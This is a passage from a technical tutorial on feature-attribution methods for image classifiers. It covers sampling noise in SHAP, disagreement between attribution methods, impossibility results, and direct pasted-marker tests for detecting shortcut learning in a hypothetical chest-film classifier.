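| The tool | Different settings, or a different question | Match the settings and compare again |
| The model, retrained on the same data | The models use different features | Explain the model in use |

### A new seed changes the ranking

Suppose one run of sampled SHAP ranks the marker first, and a second run with the same settings ranks the tumour first. More samples will reduce the noise, and Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for how many. If the software estimates features $i$ and $j$ separately, each needs about

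$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i - \hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2 + s_j^2)$$

samples. Here $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the current estimates, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples, and $z$ is 1.96 for an error rate of 5 per cent. With estimates of 0.30 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 0.4, the formula gives 492 samples per feature. Halving the gap to 0.025 raises this to 1,967. No number of samples can separate two features that are exactly tied.

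Goldwasser and Hooker also provide a test for results the engineer already has. It compares the top feature with every feature below it, accounting for the possibility that the top feature ranks first by chance. If the top feature passes, the test does the same for the second, and so on until a feature fails. With the error rate set at 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the features that passed are in the right order. On German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features, even the top feature failed the test for more than a quarter of the applicants.

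Repeating the test as samples are added, until it passes, raises the chance of a false pass. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's two algorithms, SPRT-SHAP, uses a stricter test that stays valid however often the user checks. It is so strict that in nine of ten settings it could not verify the order of the top five features. The other, StableSHAP, throws away the samples for two features it cannot separate and draws new ones. This makes the tests independent, but the chance of a false pass still grows with each test. For two tied features tested five times at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false pass is 23 per cent. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, though, StableSHAP's error rate sometimes reached the chosen limit but never exceeded it.

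When LIME selects features one after another, each selection needs a stricter threshold. For an overall error rate of 5 per cent across five features, each selection has to pass a test at the 1 per cent level.

All these guarantees require the estimates to be right on average for the chosen fill and value function. They don't cover tool bias, which extra samples cannot reduce. If the marker and the tumour still fail the test after a reasonable number of samples, the engineer should report them as tied.

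### Two methods disagree about the same model

If each tool gives the same result with a new seed, randomness isn't causing them to disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into methods that disagreed. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare attribution values, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. Instead, they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions.

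Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, which can give very different results. Suppose one tool's top three features are, in order, the marker (+), the tumour (+) and a rib (−), and another tool's are the tumour (+), the marker (+) and the rib (+). Feature agreement is the share of features that appear on both lists, which is 3/3. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, so it is 2/3. Rank agreement requires the same position but not the same sign, so it is 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires both and is 0. The other two measures compare how the tools order a set of features chosen by the user.

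Feature agreement also depends on the length of the lists being compared. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants using seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, even if the methods' rankings are unrelated.

Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tabular data, news sentences and photographs. For the news sentences, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored superpixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the results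 settled or used far more samples than usual.

Some of the disagreement follows from how the methods are defined. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient and gradient × input disagreed strongly. These two also ranked the features of the last section's linear model in opposite orders. Both rankings were correct, because the gradient measures the effect of changing each feature by the same amount, while gradient × input measures the effect of setting each feature to zero.

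In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 67 per cent of the time and gradient × input 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and two suggested a measure such as faithfulness.

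Intuition is a particularly bad guide in debugging. A radiologist who expects the model to look at the tumour will prefer the map that highlights it, and so may reject the map that correctly shows the model relying on the marker.

Sarpong and Commey propose a more careful procedure, although they have not tested it. The user should:

1. check that both tools track the same output and score the same parts of the input;
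2. compare their baselines and value functions;
3. measure each tool's sampling or approximation error against a run with a much larger budget;
4. report a real disagreement only if the tools still differ after these checks.

The first step can require some conversion. If LIME scores patches and Integrated Gradients scores pixels, the engineer can add up the pixel scores in each patch. She has to use the signed scores from before the software turns them into a heat map. If a patch has two pixels that score 3 and −3, its total is 0, but adding absolute values would give it 6 and perhaps make it the brightest patch on the film.

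Two tools can pass every check and still disagree, as occlusion and SHAP did on the hypothetical classifier for which either the marker or the tumour is enough. Their disagreement is useful because it shows that the two features interact.

### Splitting the data into regions where methods agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to differences in how methods divide credit for interactions and in whether the values they fill in for missing features depend on the remaining features. It looks for regions of the data where these differences matter little.

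One of their examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ has a mean of 0 and $x_2$ is either −1 or 1, each half the time. At the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the score for $x_1$ depends on the method until the comparison is limited to data with $x_2 = 1$:

| Score for $x_1$ | Compared with all data | Compared with data where $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change when $x_1$ is the first feature added | 0 | 3 |
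| Shapley value | 1.5 | 3 |
| Change when $x_1$ alone is removed | 3 | 3 |

GRANITE finds its regions the way a decision tree does, by trying many splits of the data, keeping the one that reduces the disagreement most, and repeating the search within each part.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model and four pairs of methods. After up to three levels of splits (at most eight regions), 2 to 16 per cent of the original disagreement remained on test data. The regions can also show patterns that a single average curve for the hour of the day would hide. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

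The method suits effects that change abruptly. A smooth interaction may need so many regions that the explanation becomes unreadable. Herbinger and colleagues have applied the method only to tabular data so far.

Comparing each input only with others in its region can also hide the importance of the feature that defines the regions. In the example, $x_2$ is constant when the data are limited to $x_2 = 1$, so every method gives it a score of zero, even though it determines whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the output. Similarly, if the engineer split her films into those with a marker and those without, all her tools would give the marker no importance in either group. Anyone who reports a regional explanation therefore has to include the split.

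### Retraining changes the map

A precise tool with fixed settings can still give a different map after the hospital retrains its classifier. Take again two columns that are always identical in the training data, and suppose the label equals their common value. The three linear models in the table all fit this data perfectly. The table shows their interventional SHAP values at the input $(1, 1)$, assuming both columns have a mean of 0. It also shows their output if the first column later drops to 0 while the second stays at 1.

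| Weights | Attributions | Output at $(0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

All three explanations are correct, each for its own model, and the last column shows why the difference matters.

Training settings can determine which model the hospital gets. A penalty on squared weights favours (0.5, 0.5), because $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$ while $1^2 + 0^2 = 1$. A penalty on absolute weights is 1 for all three models, so details of the software may determine which one training produces.

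Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, generalise this problem to rankings of global importance, meaning a feature's importance across a whole dataset. They prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (with no ties) all at once. If one good model relies more on the first column and another relies more on the second, a faithful ranking has to reverse between them, which makes it unstable. A stable ranking that contradicts neither model has to leave the two columns tied.

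The theorem assumes that training can produce such opposite models. Correlation makes that likely, but in the example above a penalty on squared weights would give (0.5, 0.5) every time. The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, who checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Lean cannot confirm that the assumptions hold for real models. Some of the numerical results assume, for instance, that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's decision trees split on it. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 per cent.

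Changing the type of model can affect explanations as much as retraining it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases for which all five models predicted the same class. The average rank correlation between SHAP explanations was 0.676 for pairs of tree-based models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree-based model and logistic regression. Across all pairs, 35.4 per cent of the correlations were below 0.5.

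The comparison counts two models as making the same prediction when one gives a defendant a risk score of 0.51 and the other gives 0.99, although they are plainly different functions. It also used exact explanations for the trees but estimated those for logistic regression from 1,000 KernelSHAP samples, even though some datasets had hundreds of features. Sampling noise may therefore account for part of the gap.

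Thackshanaramana also reports that XGBoost models trained with different seeds had identical explanations, and concludes that training variation explains none of the gap. A more likely reason for the match is that XGBoost doesn't randomly sample rows or columns by default, so a new seed produces the same model. Explanations from neural networks of the same type, whose training does depend on the seed, had an average correlation of only 0.552.

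The preprint includes a theorem that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction, and vanishes if it contains none. The second claim is too strong, because a tree can learn that risk is high for both very low and very high blood pressure, and a linear model cannot. This pattern involves only one feature, so it contains no interaction.

### Averaging models and grouping features

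Caraker and colleagues' remedy for unstable rankings, called DASH, is to train many models and average the importance of each feature. The number of models they recommend is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average importance between two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. Since 2.71 is about $1.645^2$, this corresponds to roughly a 5 per cent chance of the wrong order. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, it takes 25 models. For equally important features no number is enough, and DASH reports a tie.

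An average over models describes what the training procedure tends to produce. This is useful to a hospital that retrains its classifier every few months, but it can mislead someone debugging the current version. If the current model has weights (1, 0), an average of (0.5, 0.5) describes it incorrectly.

The hospital could instead deploy the average of all the models' outputs. Shapley values add up across models, so averaging the signed values gives exactly the attributions of this combined model. DASH averages absolute values, which does not give those attributions. For example, if there are two models and a feature adds 1 to one model's output and subtracts 1 from the other's, its average absolute importance is 1, but it contributes nothing to the combined model's output.

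Grouping avoids the need for more models. If the engineer treats the two identical columns as one feature, that feature gets an attribution of 1 in all three models, which is stable and faithful. This makes sense for two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart, or for several sensors that measure the same thing. Herbinger and colleagues extend GRANITE to such groups. But grouping would be useless for the marker and the tumour, because the engineer wants to know which of the two her classifier uses. An automatic procedure might well group them anyway, since they appear together in most of the training films.

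### When agreement counts as evidence

More samples, matched settings, regions and averaging all make explanations more consistent, but they don't check whether the explanations are right. A tool that highlighted the centre of every film would give the same map for any seed and any retrained model, and the map would contain no information about the classifier.

The same caution applies to reliability measures based on agreement. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. When this average was above 0.7, a further model agreed with the others 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. The average helps predict what another model's explanation will look like, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is correct.

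Methods that share an assumption can also make the same error, so their agreement can be misleading. In the invented example where filling an empty corner with black lowered the log-odds most, LIME, occlusion and SHAP all rank that corner above the tumour.

Still, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) argue in *XALIGN* that a pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one technique when different methods find it, though they add that this does not make the model correct or fair. Their interface shows LIME and two versions of SHAP next to the decision rules extracted from a random forest. On the German Credit dataset, all the methods and the rules linked long loan terms and large loan amounts to bad credit risk.

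For another feature, the applicant's other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules indicated the opposite. The attributions may still be right, because the interface counts how many rules mention a range of values and gives each rule equal weight, whether it applies to three applicants or three hundred. But a user who compared only the attribution methods would have had no reason to investigate further. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues judged agreement by eye and interviewed three experts, so their study does not measure how often agreeing explanations are correct.

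How much a second method adds to a diagnosis depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a tool highlights the marker in 90 per cent of cases when the model relies on it and in 20 per cent when it does not, and the engineer initially considers both possibilities equally likely. One map that highlights the marker raises the probability of reliance to 82 per cent. If a second tool with the same rates but independent errors also highlights the marker, the probability rises to 95 per cent. If the second tool always makes the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 82 per cent.

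TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, the two versions in Kathirgamanathan and colleagues' interface, both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement adds little evidence. Sometimes two results have to agree mathematically. Suppose the engineer replaces the marker with plain background, measures the drop in the log-odds, and then runs Integrated Gradients with the edited film as the baseline. The two films differ only in the marker's pixels, so completeness guarantees that the attributions of those pixels add up to the same drop, and she learns nothing new about the classifier from the match.

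Agreement between methods is useful when they answer the same question in different ways. For a vision transformer, an investigator could compare the log-odds after painting over a marker in the image with the log-odds after deleting the marker's tokens. Both test what the model does without the marker, but painting can leave visible traces, while the effect of deletion depends on how well the network handles missing patches. If the log-odds fall sharply both times but barely change when she does the same to an empty corner, the drop is unlikely to be an artefact of either procedure.

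## Deciding whether the model relies on a highlighted feature

Suppose all the engineer's maps now highlight the marker in the corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a similar result in 2019, in a well-known success for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When they applied LRP to a network that told horses from cars, it highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than in the other, so the network could use this spurious feature as a shortcut. Researchers call relying on such a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

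The apparent agreement between the map and the data might not show that the network relied on the watermark. A watermark is bright and has sharp edges, so LRP might have highlighted it even for a network with no reason to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison needed to check this in *Feature salience*.

### The same watermark in three training sets

They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so the watermark did not help predict the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than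 a random cat, where 0.5 is chance.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

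Clark and colleagues then made a watermarked copy of every test image and ran five attribution methods on both copies: DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, and two versions of LRP. They measured the average size of the attributions in the watermark's pixels, $W$, relative to the average over all $D$ pixels:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|}.$$

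The watermark covers 12 per cent of the image, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark gets about 24 per cent of the total attribution. The RIW was typically near 1 on images without the watermark and near 2 on images with it, whichever dataset the network had been trained on.

The next table shows how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained, as a percentage ($100 \times R^2$).

| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Training set, all three compared | Training set, 80/20 against half of each |
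|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 45 | 31 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 10 | 2 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 8 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 15 | 3 |

The last column matters most for debugging. A network that used the watermark as a shortcut and one that had no reason to use it produced nearly the same maps. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

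Brightness explains part of this. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, the networks classified the images about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the networks trained with watermarks.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives attributions that depend on how the software stores brightness, as the earlier comparison of two digit classifiers showed. In a linear model where 0 stands for black, a watermark that raises a pixel's brightness from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the size of the pixel's attribution in the same proportion. If 0 stands for white, the same watermark lowers the stored value from 0.5 to 0.1, and the size of the attribution falls in proportion.

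Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with overall lightness. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half the animal pictures and lightening half the vehicle pictures. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on data where lightness no longer predicted the class, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of attribution to the lightness channel rose with the lightness of the test image, even for networks trained on normalised pictures. The exception, DeconvNet, attributed more to lightness on both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned the lightness shortcut.

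### Using a feature is different from predicting the label with it

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect the test image and are largely independent of the model. To judge that conclusion, the engineer has to distinguish whether the model's output depends on a feature from whether the feature predicts the label.

The answers differ for a suppressor. Let $y$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ a disturbance unrelated to it, and suppose the model receives

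$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which exactly equals $y$. By itself, $x_2$ contains no information about $y$, but the model needs it to remove the disturbance. Suppose a film has a tumour signal of $y = 1$ and the scanner adds a brightness of $d = 3$. The inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. If the engineer sets $x_2$ to zero, the output becomes 4. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and SHAP attribute 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. The −3 correctly describes how the output depends on $x_2$, but a reader could mistake it for evidence that $x_2$ predicts tumours.

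| | The feature predicts the label in the training data | The feature does not predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| **The output depends on it** | A genuine sign of disease, or a shortcut | A suppressor, or something unfamiliar that disturbs the model |
| **The output does not depend on it** | A clue the model ignores | Irrelevant |

Clark and colleagues hold that an attribution method should give importance only to features associated with the label. By that standard, giving any importance to a suppressor is an error. But someone debugging a model usually needs to know first whether the model depends on a feature, and some of the attributions in the watermark study may be right about that.

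A watermark on half of the cats and half of the dogs can act as a suppressor, because it covers part of the animal and a network that recognises the watermark can partly subtract it. Watermarks also affected the networks trained without them. The AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of each class had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The lower figure suggests that the watermark pushed their output towards "cat", though the AUROC on that test set varied by about 0.03 between networks. Attribution to the watermark was higher for these networks than for any others, and some of it may reflect a real effect on the output.

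Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the effect. Suppose one network uses a watermark as evidence for "dog", and its attributions for four watermark pixels are 2, 1, 1 and 1. A second network uses the watermark only to clean up the picture, and its attributions for the same pixels are 2, −2, 1 and −1. The signed values add up to 5 for the first network and 0 for the second, but the absolute values add up to 5 and 6, so the harmless second network appears to rely on the watermark slightly more.

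The claim that attributions are largely independent of the model is therefore too strong. The training set explained up to 31 per cent of the variation when all three were compared. The study also covers only five methods with default settings, on one simple kind of convolutional network, and omits LIME, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. But dependence on the model cannot explain why reversing the colour coding changed the maps so much. For the methods tested, a highlighted watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut.

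The same caution applies to reassuring maps. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the tissue around them. If the engineer's map highlights the tumour, that may be because the tumour is bright.

Confirming that a feature is a suppressor also changes what she should do about it. The networks trained with watermarks on half of each class did equally well on all three test sets, so forcing them to ignore the watermark would not have helped and might have made them worse. A suppressor can still cause errors later, for example if another hospital's software always records $x_2$ as zero, in which case the model above will output $y + d$.

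The model and its training data also cannot show whether a feature that predicts the label will keep predicting it. Clark and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that causes both the symptoms of a disease and visible changes in a scan. The changes do not cause the symptoms, but they may predict the disease in every hospital, unlike a marker that one hospital's radiologists add by hand.

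### Why very different models can have the same attribution

A method less sensitive to brightness could still fail to show whether the model relies on the marker. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that follow any behaviour of interest near the input and continue as a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.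 Finally, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about.

Suppose the engineer wants to know how the "tumour" score changes as the marker's brightness, which is 0.5 on this film, varies between 0.4 and 0.6. The baseline brightness is 0. The table shows the scores of four imaginary models that respond only to the marker. Each score changes linearly between the brightness levels shown.

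| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution of the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

When only one feature is active, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.5 minus the score at 0. Models A and B have the same attribution, although A ignores the marker and B responds strongly to small changes in it. C and D also share an attribution but behave differently. The attribution therefore does not help the engineer tell a sensitive model from an insensitive one.

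The proof does the same for any two behaviours by fixing each model's behaviour near the input, then changing the function further away until the difference from the baseline produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the models can be constructed so that the other features have no effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. The user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model has one behaviour or the other. Specificity is the probability of being right when the model has the first behaviour, such as ignoring the marker, and sensitivity is the probability of being right when it has the second. Both refer to the model for which the user's rule works worst. Whatever the rule,

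$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem leaves several uses of attributions intact. For example, the attributions in the table correctly give the difference in score between a brightness of 0 and a brightness of 0.5, so the engineer can rely on them if she wants to know that difference. The theorem applies when she uses a comparison with a distant baseline to draw conclusions about changes near the film.

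It also does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. At a brightness of 0.5, the gradient is 0 for models A and C and 2 for models B and D, so it separates the two pairs correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always do this if the changes are small enough. The gradient is not reliable for larger changes, such as removing the marker.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and models trained in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted which way the output would move and whether it would move much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some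 of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

The image results are less relevant to the marker than they look, because each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel slightly may have almost no effect on the output. A method that fails to predict such tiny effects can still detect a large effect from several hundred pixels together.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach: define the change of interest and run the model on inputs changed in that way. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether making the marker brighter by up to 0.05 can move the score by at least 0.01, and she knows that the score never changes by more than the brightness does. If some increase in that range moves the score that much, the score must differ from its original value over a stretch of brightness at least 0.01 wide, which is a fifth of the range. Each run at a brightness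 chosen at random from the range therefore has at least a 20 per cent chance of revealing the effect, and 11 runs have at least a $1 - 0.8^{11}$, or 91 per cent, chance. If the model doesn't use the marker, the score never moves, so the test gives no false alarms.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when many features can vary independently. For ten pixels and similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to reach 90 per cent sensitivity. But the engineer only has to compare a film with the marker to the same film without it, not search every possible pattern of pixels.

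### Testing the marker directly

Clark and colleagues used matched pairs of images to compare maps. The engineer can use the same kind of pairs to compare the model's outputs, and she needs no attribution tool to do it. Before she starts, she should decide how large an effect would matter in practice. She can then proceed as follows:

1. Collect healthy films without a marker, and make a copy of each with the marker pasted where it normally appears.
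2. Make another copy with a control patch of the same size in the same place. It should be about as bright as the marker and have similar edges, but no meaning. The marker with its letters scrambled would do.
3. Run the model on all three versions. For film $i$, record how much the marker changes the log-odds, $m_i$, and how much the control patch changes them, $c_i$.
4. Calculate the difference $e_i = m_i - c_i$ for each film, then the average difference and its margin of error.
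5. Check that the edited films look like real ones to the model.

With $n$ films and a standard deviation $s$ of the differences, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

$$\bar e \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose the marker raises the log-odds by 1.30 on average over 100 films, and the control patch raises them by 0.25. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 1.05 ± 0.29. An effect of that size multiplies the odds by about 2.9, so the marker, which has nothing to do with the patient's health, would raise the tumour probability of a healthy film from 20 to 42 per cent.

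She should report the results for the marker and the control separately, as well as the difference between them. If the model responds to any bright rectangle in the corner, both patches might raise the log-odds by 1.30. The difference would then be zero, even though the model relies on the marker in practice. Pasting both patches in other empty parts of the film, as in the earlier test with a grey square, will help her tell whether the model is reacting to that corner or to the patches.

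Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the average, as they can in the KL divergence, so she should also plot the individual differences or count the predictions that change. If several films come from the same patient, she should average their differences first and count patients instead of films, or the interval will be too narrow.

A result near zero is informative only if the interval is narrow. Suppose she has decided that an effect below 0.3 does not matter. With an interval from −0.05 to 0.20, she can treat the marker as harmless on films like these, but with one from −0.6 to 0.8, she cannot. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many films.

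She should also run the test in reverse, by removing the marker from tumour films and filling the area with plain background. As a control, she should remove and refill an equally large piece of background elsewhere. The two tests can give different results. In the imaginary classifier from the first section, either the marker or the tumour is enough for a score of 0.9. Removing the marker from a tumour film therefore doesn't change the score, but adding it to a healthy film raises the score by 0.8, so she would miss the shortcut if she tested only tumour films.

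The realism check in step 5 guards against mistaking the traces of editing for the effect of the marker. She can cut the marker out of films that originally had one, fill the gap, paste the marker back and compare each film's log-odds with those of the untouched version. The two should be almost the same. If they differ by 0.8, an effect of 1.05 is weak evidence that the model relies on the marker.

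To check whether the marker looks natural on a different film, which a round trip with the same pixels cannot test, she can train a small classifier to tell pasted markers from original ones in cropped corners. Accuracy near 50 per cent on new crops means the classifier found no obvious trace of pasting. The crops have to exclude the rest of the film because most of the original markers are on tumour films and the pasted ones are on healthy films, so a classifier could easily use the lungs to tell them apart.

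If the marker has a clear effect, the engineer can count how often it appears on tumour films and on healthy films in the training data. A strong association means the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. If there is no association, the marker may be a suppressor, and she should measure the accuracy with and without it before trying to make the model ignore it. The count can miss a marker that matters only in combination with something else, such as one that indicates a tumour on films from portable scanners and a healthy patient on all others. Repeating the count for each type of scanner would reveal this.

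### Shortcuts that nobody can paste onto an image

The direct test requires a feature that the engineer can add or remove. She can't do this with a patient's sex, although a network can often recognise it from a chest X-ray or a brain scan. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It looks for a shortcut in the attributions of a whole dataset by comparing three models:

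- the model under investigation
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the label is not associated with sex
- a model trained to predict sex from the same kind of images

The software makes a map for every test image with each model, divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images. If the model under investigation uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex model more than the shared reference explains. A partial correlation measures this. Write $r_{TS}$ for the correlation between the tested model and the sex model, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{SB}$ for their correlations with the reference model. Then

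$$r_{TS \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is $0.5/0.69$, or about 0.72. Comparing with a reference model helps with the problem that Clark and colleagues found, because all three models produce maps of the same images. A bright region that receives attribution in every model's maps should largely cancel out.

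Achara and colleagues tested the method on hair colour in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They created shortcuts by choosing the training data. For the faces, 4,975 of the 10,000 training images showed blond women and 4,975 showed men who were not blond, so sex predicted the label in all but 50 images.

The partial correlations for these models ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As Achara and colleagues added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, as expected if it measures reliance on the shortcut.

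They also checked whether a simple classifier could read sex from the models' internal activity. For the faces, it did so almost perfectly with both the biased ResNet-50 (an AUROC of 0.98) and the balanced one (0.97). A network can therefore contain information about a feature whether or not it uses that feature as a shortcut.

An intervention gives the best evidence that OSCAR finds regions that matter. In the biased ResNet-50 for faces, Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspected regions and increased that of the regions linked to the task. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but stayed at 21 per cent on average when they used shuffled versions of the same map. On X-rays, one network improved only from 26 to 30 per cent, and another got slightly worse.

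The method requires someone to suspect the attribute and label it. The images also have to line up so that a region means the same thing in each, and the attributions have to be reasonably sound. The significance test shuffles the regions at random, but neighbouring regions of a Grad-CAM map tend to have similar values, so the results probably look more certain than they are. If the engineer can paste the marker onto a film, she will learn more from the direct test, and she won't have to train two extra models.

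### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Both tests start with a suspicion. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues used in 2019, searches for unknown shortcuts by grouping similar heat maps. It computes the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and then divides the images into clusters. A person looks at a few maps from each cluster to see what they have in common. One cluster of scans might have maps centred on the lungs, and another might have maps centred on a corner.

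*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes an easy case in which half of the handwritten zeros were coloured red and all the other digits were left white. The maps for the zeros formed two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. In the paper's main experiments, which had little data and very few exceptions to the shortcut, SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. These conditions are common in medicine. The clusters also inherit any bias in the maps. If a tool highlights every bright marker, films with markers may form a cluster even when the model does not use the markers, so the direct test is still needed when a cluster appears.

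Delzer and Bender also compared ways of correcting a model once a shortcut is found. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited versions of the images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. This method does not depend on heat maps, so its success supports editing images more than it supports using heat maps.

A saliency map can also miss a shortcut when the shortcut feature is absent from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep training images. The test images had no square, and the network often misclassified sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint that the missing square was the cause.

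They found it by tracing the prediction back to the training images. Their method first measures how similar the effects of two images on the network's weights would be. If $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights for a test image and a training image, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{test}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

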